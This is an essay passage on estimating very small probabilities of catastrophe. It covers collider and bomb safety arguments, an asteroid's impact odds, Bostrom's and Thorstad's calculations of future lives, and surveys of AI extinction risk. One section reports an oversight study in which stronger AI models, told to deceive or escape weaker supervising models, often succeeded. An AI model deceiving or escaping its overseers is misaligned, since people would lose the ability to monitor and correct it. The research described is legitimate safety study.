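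Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, and objects that such a figure means little when the chance that it is wrong is so much larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this objection into a formula. A safety argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of disaster is the probability of disaster with a sound argument plus the probability of disaster with an unsound one. Each of these is a product of two probabilities, which gives

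P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

A safety report estimates only P(disaster if the argument is sound). Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is unsound, and in that case the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. Then

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

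or just over one in a million. The possibility of argument error has made the disaster a thousand times as probable as the report claimed, and the report's own figure now accounts for only about a thousandth of the total.

Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test also made a serious error. They understood the underlying physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

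The safety case for an older collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, had similar weaknesses. One paper put the chance that the collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The paper also said the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this does not follow from the bound, because a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ over 500 million years adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

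Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a further flaw in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. The case rested partly on the Earth and the Moon having survived billions of years of cosmic rays. But nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, so we would see a surviving planet even if most planets like ours had been destroyed.

### Why argument error does not justify any number

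Doubting the argument is not enough to turn a reassuring number into an alarming one, because the formula's result also depends on how likely the disaster is if the argument is unsound. The table varies only that likelihood, keeping the claimed risk at one in a billion and the chance of error at one in a thousand.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
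| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| certain | 1 in 1,000 |

Even in the last row, the overall risk is only 1 in 1,000. To argue for a higher risk, a critic must show that the argument has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. To get close to 1 in 1,000, the critic must explain why a mistake in the safety report would make disaster almost certain. It usually would not, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom fixed the flaw they had found, their new bound on the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the earlier one.

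A second argument helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. If disaster then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening when both are unsound, argument error adds one in a billion to the risk. Arguments that rely on the same theory provide less protection, because one mistake can undermine them all. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend independent checks, including a team whose job is to argue that the danger is real.

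They also consider the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that the possible harms cancel, like the mugger's opposite promises, because no known mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster. A collider is different because physicists have described specific ways it could do harm.

Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied with the case for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk of a disaster that kills all 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument must be below about 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. It was reasonable to ask for a justification, but there is a good case for such a figure, because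 an error in the safety argument would not by itself produce a black hole that is stable, uncharged and fast-growing, and much of the evidence against such a black hole would remain.

The chance that an argument is unsound also lowers estimates close to certainty. Suppose an argument gives a 99.9% chance of catastrophe but has a 10% chance of being unsound, and you would put the risk at 5% if it were. Your overall estimate should be about 90%.

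### An asteroid with good data

Astronomers could keep checking their estimate of the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 against new measurements. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, and early calculations showed a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives its width as 40 to 90 metres, large enough to devastate a local area. An asteroid of that size hits the Earth every few thousand years on average, according to an ESA statement quoted by Q107, a Canadian radio station. Unlike physicists assessing a new machine, astronomers therefore had a known impact frequency and a reliable theory of orbits.

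NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth passed 1% in January, reached 2.3%, and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object that large. The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and was 0.004% by 24 February.

The rise came from better measurements, not from a change in the asteroid's course. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line through the Earth somewhere within a stretch 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations narrow the stretch to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If the next observations narrow it further and the Earth is outside it, the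 chance falls to zero.

NASA's Paul Chodas predicted this pattern while the estimate was still high, saying that the probability would probably rise and then suddenly fall to zero, according to Michigan Public (2025). A forecaster who thinks the figure will probably rise should not raise it for that reason alone. Suppose the figure is 1%, and the next observations have an 80% chance of raising it to 1.25% and a 20% chance of reducing it to zero. The average after the observations is still 1%, so 1% is the right estimate now. The later fall also does not show that 3.1% was wrong, since about 97 out of 100 warnings at that level should be false alarms.

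The agencies spent the intervening weeks gathering information. The International Asteroid Warning Network alerted astronomers once the chance of impact passed 1%, large telescopes kept tracking the asteroid, and NASA and ESA planned to measure its size with the James Webb Space Telescope. Their time was limited, because after April the asteroid would be too faint to observe until about June 2028. But the possible impact was nearly eight years away, and each night of observation cost little. A 3% risk was enough to justify further observation, and the agencies did not yet have to choose between ignoring the asteroid and trying to deflect it.

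### Looking for a similar calculation for AI

People cite atmospheric ignition to support opposite conclusions about AI. In September 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* praised the Manhattan Project physicists for investigating the danger until they had enough evidence to make a decision. It asked for the same discipline from AI developers who warn of catastrophe, including the head of Anthropic, who had just called for slower development. The article is right that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. But the physicists tried to show that the air would not burn, rather than waiting for Teller to prove that it would. Their approach puts the burden of proof on people who want to go ahead.

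In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that the atomic bomb's designers calculated the danger of igniting the atmosphere and found it negligible, whereas leading AI scientists say that nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than people. This is a good reason not to offer the reassurance that physicists could give in 1945. It does not establish how likely a disaster is, because not knowing how to control a system does not tell us what the system would do.

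Some researchers want to calculate the probability that people lose control of an AI far more capable than themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) propose calling it the "Compton constant". They studied four games in which a weaker AI model tries to supervise a stronger one that is trying to deceive or escape it. They rated the models on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often a chain of supervisors would succeed across a 400-point gap, with each model that passed inspection helping to supervise a stronger one.

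| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in computer code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape in a simulated AI company | 9.4% |

These numbers are not estimates of the Compton constant. A judge who guesses at random wins half the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The stronger models tried to deceive only because the researchers told them to, and escaping in a role-playing game is much easier than escaping from a real company. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and suggest that more realistic tests could eventually produce a usable figure.

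Even an accurate figure would cover only one attempt at control. If each attempt has an independent chance p of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, this falls below half after seven attempts. Reducing the number of attempts could therefore matter as much as making each one safer.

According to PC Gamer, Tegmark has called on AI companies to calculate the constant, and puts it at 90% himself. The main objection is that AI has no settled theory on which to base the calculation, whereas the bomb calculation could rely on physics. The safety factor in the 1946 report compares two rates of energy flow, and physical laws imply that a reaction will die out if it loses more energy than it produces. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) offers a similar-looking model of AI, which compares the growth of AI capabilities with the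 growth of people's ability to oversee them. In one example, diverting enough research effort to oversight prevents runaway growth in capabilities, but oversight still does not keep pace. However, the paper describes its use of the ratio of oversight to capabilities to measure safety as "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment", and nobody knows what ratio, if any, would be safe.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this difference is one of degree. Engineers had too few past launches to calculate the odds of disaster when they warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. People who manage risks often have to rely on rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore a warning until it comes with a precise probability. But the Challenger engineers knew far more about rockets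 than anyone knows about a superintelligent AI, which has no predecessors to learn from.

The argument-error formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a model of AI oversight puts the chance of losing control at 1 in 1,000, and you think the model is as likely to be unsound as sound. If you would put the chance at 5% without the model, your new estimate is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%

Someone who started at 0.1% would stay there. If the model instead gave Tegmark's 90%, your estimate would be 47.5% and theirs would be about 45%. An alarming model would greatly change both people's estimates even though they give it only a 50% chance of being right, so they have good reason to examine its assumptions first. The Oak Ridge physicists could test the assumptions about nitrogen in an accelerator, because nitrogen nuclei follow the same laws there as in a fireball. AI researchers can test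 oversight on today's models, but they do not yet know whether the results will hold for much more capable ones.

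## Bostrom's estimate of the lives at stake in the far future

In his argument about humanity's future, Bostrom counts both the people alive now and everyone who would never be born if humanity died out, so the size of the outcome is as hard to estimate as its probability. The physicists who checked the bomb and the collider argued only about the probability, because nobody disputed how many people were alive.

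### Counting lives by counting stars

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space. Our region of the universe, the Virgo Supercluster, contains about 10¹³ stars. A civilisation with very advanced technology might draw enough power from each star for 10⁴² computing operations per second, and a human brain performs something like 10¹⁷. If software can have experiences, the supercluster could then support

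10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at a time, or about 10³⁸ hundred-year lives per century. For readers who doubt that software can be conscious, Bostrom also imagines ten billion biological people around each star. Even on this count, every second of delay in settling the supercluster costs more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom advises people who want to maximise total welfare to put safety ahead of speed when developing technology, even though delay also loses potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction would lose all of them. If the opportunity to create these lives lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time.

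The most famous figure comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could support at least 10⁵² lives. The paper also gives a much lower figure that doesn't depend on space settlement or conscious software. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives in total. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation.

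### A factor of ten billion

Bostrom next considers someone who thinks the figure of 10⁵² has only a 1% chance of being correct. In a sentence that Tarsney quotes, he concludes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion people. The inputs give a different answer:

- Expected lives at stake: 10⁵² × 1% = 10⁵⁰
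- Reduction in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
- Expected lives saved: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

The published product, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10²⁰, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. A reader got 10³⁰ in the forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and nobody there found a hidden assumption that would explain the difference. The published figure would be right for a reduction of 10⁻³⁰.

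The slip understates Bostrom's case, and correcting it would not change his advice, but it is still a bad sign. Donors would soon notice if an ordinary charity misstated its results by a factor of ten billion, but 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ lives both far outweigh anything else a person could do with the money. When errors of that size make no practical difference, readers have little reason to check the inputs, which could be wrong by much more.

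### Thorstad's three corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that creating more happy lives is good and that people should maximise expected value. He disputes the modelling, and begins with Bostrom's lower figure of 10¹⁶ lives.

Thorstad's first correction is to distinguish the risk of extinction in one century from the risk over all time. Humanity has to survive ten million centuries for all 10¹⁶ people to live. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r must be no higher than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, which is slightly too low.) Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, about 100,000 times as high. So a reduction of 10⁻⁸ in the risk over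 all time, which sounds minute, may require an enormous fall in the risk per century, and future generations would have to keep it that low.

The second correction assumes that people today can change the risk only in their own century. Those who survive it still face the risks of the next century and the one after that. If each century of human life is worth v and the risk in each later century is r, the expected value of getting through this century is v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v/r. Lowering this century's risk by f is therefore worth

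f × v / r

a formula that Thorstad also gives in *High risk, low reward*. In Bostrom's example, v is a billion lives and f is 10⁻⁸. The table stops counting after a billion years.

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected lives saved by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 63 million |
| none | 100 million |

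With a continuing risk of 20%, Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives falls to 50. High risk in later centuries makes it less valuable to prevent extinction now, although people usually argue that extinction deserves attention because the risk is high. Anyone who thinks that the present risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must believe in what Thorstad calls the "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there.

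The correction also raises the cost estimate for a more realistic proposal. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assessed spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of pandemics that could end humanity. In one of their models, this cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that the cost would be $1,800 to $5,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in this century and the total risk of extinction is 1% per century, or $35,000 to $100,000 if the total risk is 20% per century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

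Thorstad's last correction concerns population. Bostrom estimates population from how many people a place could support, while demographers project it from how many children people will have. For decades, birth rates in most rich countries have been too low to keep the population steady. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A reduction of 10⁻⁸ would then save at most 300 of them in expectation, even if no other danger ever arose.

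Population matters even if people do settle space. Thorstad uses a model of Tarsney's in which humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, reducing the risk of extinction is better than funding global health if the continuing risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each new planet before they move on, the continuing risk has to be below about 0.15%.

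A birth rate of 1.66 is a shaky basis for forecasting many centuries ahead. It also doesn't apply to software minds, which could multiply by copying. Thorstad accepts that such minds might come much closer than humans to filling the available space, so his population argument is weakest against Bostrom's largest estimate, which counts software minds.

### A small chance of lasting safety

The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped work out the argument-error formula, replied to the paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* under a post of the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agrees that humanity can last a billion years only if the risk falls to roughly one in a billion per year. But Bostrom's argument needs only some chance that the risk will fall that far, and the donation or policy under discussion doesn't have to cause the fall. Ord suggests that a one-in-a-million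 chance would be enough, though he thinks the true chance is much higher. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so such low risks do occur in nature.

One in a billion per year is about 1 in 10 million per century, the fourth row of the table. Suppose you give that future a 1% chance, and otherwise expect a risk of 20% in every century. The same reduction of 10⁻⁸ now saves

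1% × 63 million + 99% × 50 ≈ 630,000 lives

Thorstad's figure of 50 is therefore right only for someone who is almost certain that the danger will continue. But Ord's minimum of one in a million is too low for this example, because it would add only 63 lives to the 50. It is much better suited to a case with 10⁵² lives at stake.

A later reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, uses the larger figure of 10⁵² and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right, so that reducing existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ saves an expected 10²⁸ lives. If there is a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first, the expected number falls to 10²⁶. If there is also only a 1% chance that people will want to fill space with happy minds, it falls to 10²⁴. The probability of a large future would have to fall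 as fast as its size grows to cancel such numbers, and it is hard to be confident that it does.

The arithmetic is correct, and Thorstad's corrections cannot refute the figure of 10⁵² on their own. But the same post also argues that 10⁵² is far too low, because there might be a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 2 to the power of a quadrillion happy minds, or some chance of creating infinitely many. The estimate then no longer depends on stars or computers, and anyone who wants a different result can name a larger number, as the mugger did. Ord concedes that unlikely extremes can account for much of the total in such estimates, and that there is a decent case against comparing such options by their expected values.

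### What $100 buys

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important effects of our actions today are on the far future. They acknowledge that their argument may depend on a controversial view of very small probabilities. Their main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, but they sympathise with the worry that this figure rests on tiny credences in speculative scenarios. They therefore repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ lives. The lowest estimate gives no credence to space settlement or conscious software, and assumes ten billion lives per century for a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper instead derives 10¹⁴ from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years.

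Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10%, and they use 0.1% for the coming century to be cautious. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would eliminate at least 1% of this risk. That lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1% × 1% = 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹² per $100. They compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

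The first three rows of the table are theirs. The others apply the same reduction of 10⁻¹² to smaller futures.

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| 10¹⁴ (Earth only) | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| 50 billion (10 billion per century, with a continuing risk of 20%) | 0.05 | twice as many |
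| 25 billion (falling birth rates) | 0.025 | the same |
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 0.008 | about a third as many |

Even without space travel or software minds, AI safety spending is still far more cost-effective than bednets. Its advantage nearly vanishes if either the continuing danger or the fall in births is as bad as Thorstad fears. The result then depends on how much good the spending does, and Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence on that. To match bednets, $1 billion has to prevent one in 400,000 of the catastrophes if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, but one in 200 if 50 billion are. Their figures also describe the field in 2021, when the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. Later donations may achieve less.

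The smaller estimates avoid the objection that a huge future is too improbable to count, but the chance that a $100 donation changes anything is still one in a trillion. A government that spent the whole billion would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing anything. Buffon would have ignored a chance that small, while Condorcet would have counted it.

### Pulling a rough estimate toward a prior

Researchers have tested bednets in randomised trials, but estimates of the effect of AI safety spending are guesses. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in his blog post *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* that donors should not take estimates of such different quality at face value. He pointed out that a donor already has a prior, meaning some idea of how much good charitable projects usually do. The more careful an estimate is, the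 further it should move the donor from that prior.

If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted figure is

prior average + w × (estimate − prior average), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the prior, and e is the typical error in the estimate. Suppose that projects save two lives per $10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of two. A careful study finds that project A saves four lives, with a typical error of one. Then w is 4/5, and the adjusted figure is 3.6 lives. A rough calculation for project B gives 100 lives, with a typical error of 50. Then w is 4/2,504, and the adjusted figure is about 2.2 lives. The donor should choose A, although the estimate for B is 25 times as high.

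Exaggeration doesn't help B. If its promoters claim a million lives and the typical error grows to half a million, the adjusted figure falls back to almost exactly two. This is a good answer to the mugger, because he gives no better evidence for a large promise than for a small one.

The adjustment is so strong partly because a bell curve makes extreme results almost impossible. A project that saved 100 lives would be 49 standard deviations above the average, yet some projects probably are hundreds of times better than others. Suppose the donor instead applies the same formula to the number of zeros in the number of lives saved. A typical project saves one life, with a spread of one zero, and someone estimates that another project saves 10³⁰, with a typical error of three zeros. Then w is 1/10, and the donor's median estimate becomes 1,000 lives, which is still a thousand times as many as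 a typical project saves. So how far Karnofsky's argument weakens Bostrom's depends on the shape of the prior, and past charities may be a poor guide to projects meant to prevent extinction.

Defenders can also object that they have already allowed for their doubts. Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% to be cautious, and a donor who discounts their result again may count the same doubt twice. But it is hard to allow for a factor nobody has thought of. Thorstad argues that since earlier calculations left out three important factors, they probably left out others.

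### The price of a pint

In Balfour's story, the mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and hands him some of Bostrom's research. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and it will finish the only effective one in time if somebody buys another £2 pint, because it is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the rest of the story one in a million. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, buying the mugger a pint saves

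10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that something else will probably kill humanity later, and puts the chance at 99%. That leaves a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days of a 20,000-day life (Balfour's text has 200 days), and Pascal buys the pint.

Pascal gave in too soon, because a 99% chance of extinction at some point in a billion years means a risk of only about one in two million per century. If the risk were 20% per century, the expected future would hold five billion lives. The £2 pint would then be worth about two and a half hours of life, while the same £2 spent on bednets would buy more than a week. But if Pascal thinks there is even a 1% chance of lasting safety, the pint is worth more than three years of life and the mugger's argument succeeds again, so Thorstad's corrections answer the argument only for someone who is very sure of them.

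The mugger then warns Pascal that all his choices are like this one. Driving to one supermarket takes him past diplomatic buildings, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that that supermarket's calming blue packaging might make some future leader less rash. But the two effects, like the opposite promises in the alley, are unlikely to cancel exactly, so Pascal will have to spend his life working out which is larger.

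On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 donation to AI safety has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, only a thousand times the probability that Pascal assigns to the pint. But the two numbers are small for different reasons. The donation has a tiny effect because it funds one ten-millionth of a large programme, and ten million such donations would together have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The pint's probability is small because the mugger's story is incredible, and ten million pints would not make it more credible.

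### People now alive

Defenders can also leave future generations out of the argument. Ord notes that some people consider the danger to everyone now alive a large enough reason to act. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, AI safety spending saves a living person for about $12,500, which is more than it costs to save a life with bednets. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% instead of 0.1%, and the spending still prevents 1% of catastrophes, the cost falls to $1,250, less than with bednets. This comparison depends on the probability of catastrophe and on what the money achieves, and doesn't require an estimate of how many people will live in the future.

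In 2003, Bostrom considered the view that only existing people matter. He estimated that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss roughly comparable to those from poverty and disease. On this view, he thought, existential risk would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. Someone who holds it also has a reason to want faster progress, because new technology might greatly lengthen the lives of people who would otherwise die before it arrived.

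## Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction

If only people now alive count, raising the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% is enough to make AI safety spending a better buy than bednets instead of a worse one, so it matters how such estimates are made. There are no past cases to count and no agreed theory to calculate from. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Most published figures come from asking people how likely they think the whole disaster is. Others come from multiplying the probabilities people assign to the steps that would lead to it.

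### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the most elaborate attempt to collect such credences, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Participants first made forecasts privately, then debated them in online teams and could revise them. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

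By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Individual estimates varied widely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. The estimates from those two quarters differ by at least a factor of a hundred.

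In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the private median estimates were initially 6% for the AI experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. After months of argument, the difference in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger was not sure that persuasion had caused the change, because news about AI safety could also have reassured the experts.

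The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to their knowledge of AI. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and the expert median includes only the forecasts of experts who agreed to do so.

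*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses how well the participants predicted one another's answers as a clue to who was right. Superforecasters in the best fifth of predictors put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, while those in the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This is weak evidence for the lower figures. People who understand their opponents' arguments best may end up less worried, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own answer is typical will predict other people's answers well without understanding their arguments.

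### Checking the forecasts in 2025

By 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this result and three other tests of AI ability, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

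The experts' better forecasts on these four tests do not establish that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' figures, and multiplying the corresponding ratios for all four tests gives about 65. But multiplying them treats the results as independent, when all four reflect the surprising speed at which language models improved. The results are also evidence about how fast AI improves, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about what a very capable system would do.

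Across all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about 2100, so these results give little help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%. Before the tournament, its organisers had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

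Before this check, the institute had brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI to find out why, and Karger described the results in the 2024 interview. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at around 0.1%, and the worried group put it at around 25%. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the problem, and Karger thinks they largely understood one another by the end, but their estimates barely changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that answering even the most useful question that resolves by 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

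Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when AI might cause such harm.

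### Similar questions about different outcomes

Other researchers have surveyed more people, or done so more recently, but seldom about the same outcome. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the same question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). In May and June 2026, a panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. Panel members answered once assuming slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming rapid progress, in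 which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or comparable disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
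| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
| Language models, 2026 | extinction or comparable disempowerment | none | 10% |

These rows give probabilities for different outcomes, so they don't show a single probability rising. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive. Multiplying a probability from one row by the size of the outcome in another therefore gives the wrong answer. The panel's 10% chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity implies an expected toll of at least 80 million of the eight billion people alive. Multiplying 10% by all eight billion gives 800 million, which would be right only if every such disaster killed everybody.

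The panel's estimates for nearer dates differed even more between the two scenarios. By 2030, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

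AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 survey's figure of 5% on the grounds that three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5% and the fourth produced 10%. But all four versions were fairly similar, and a larger change elsewhere in the survey had a larger effect. *Is it so much to ask*, a forum post, notes that the median respondent expected AI to match humans at every task by 2047 but to automate all human labour only by 2116. Some researchers also refused to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined because he thought many questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If many people who share his view also declined, the median is too high.

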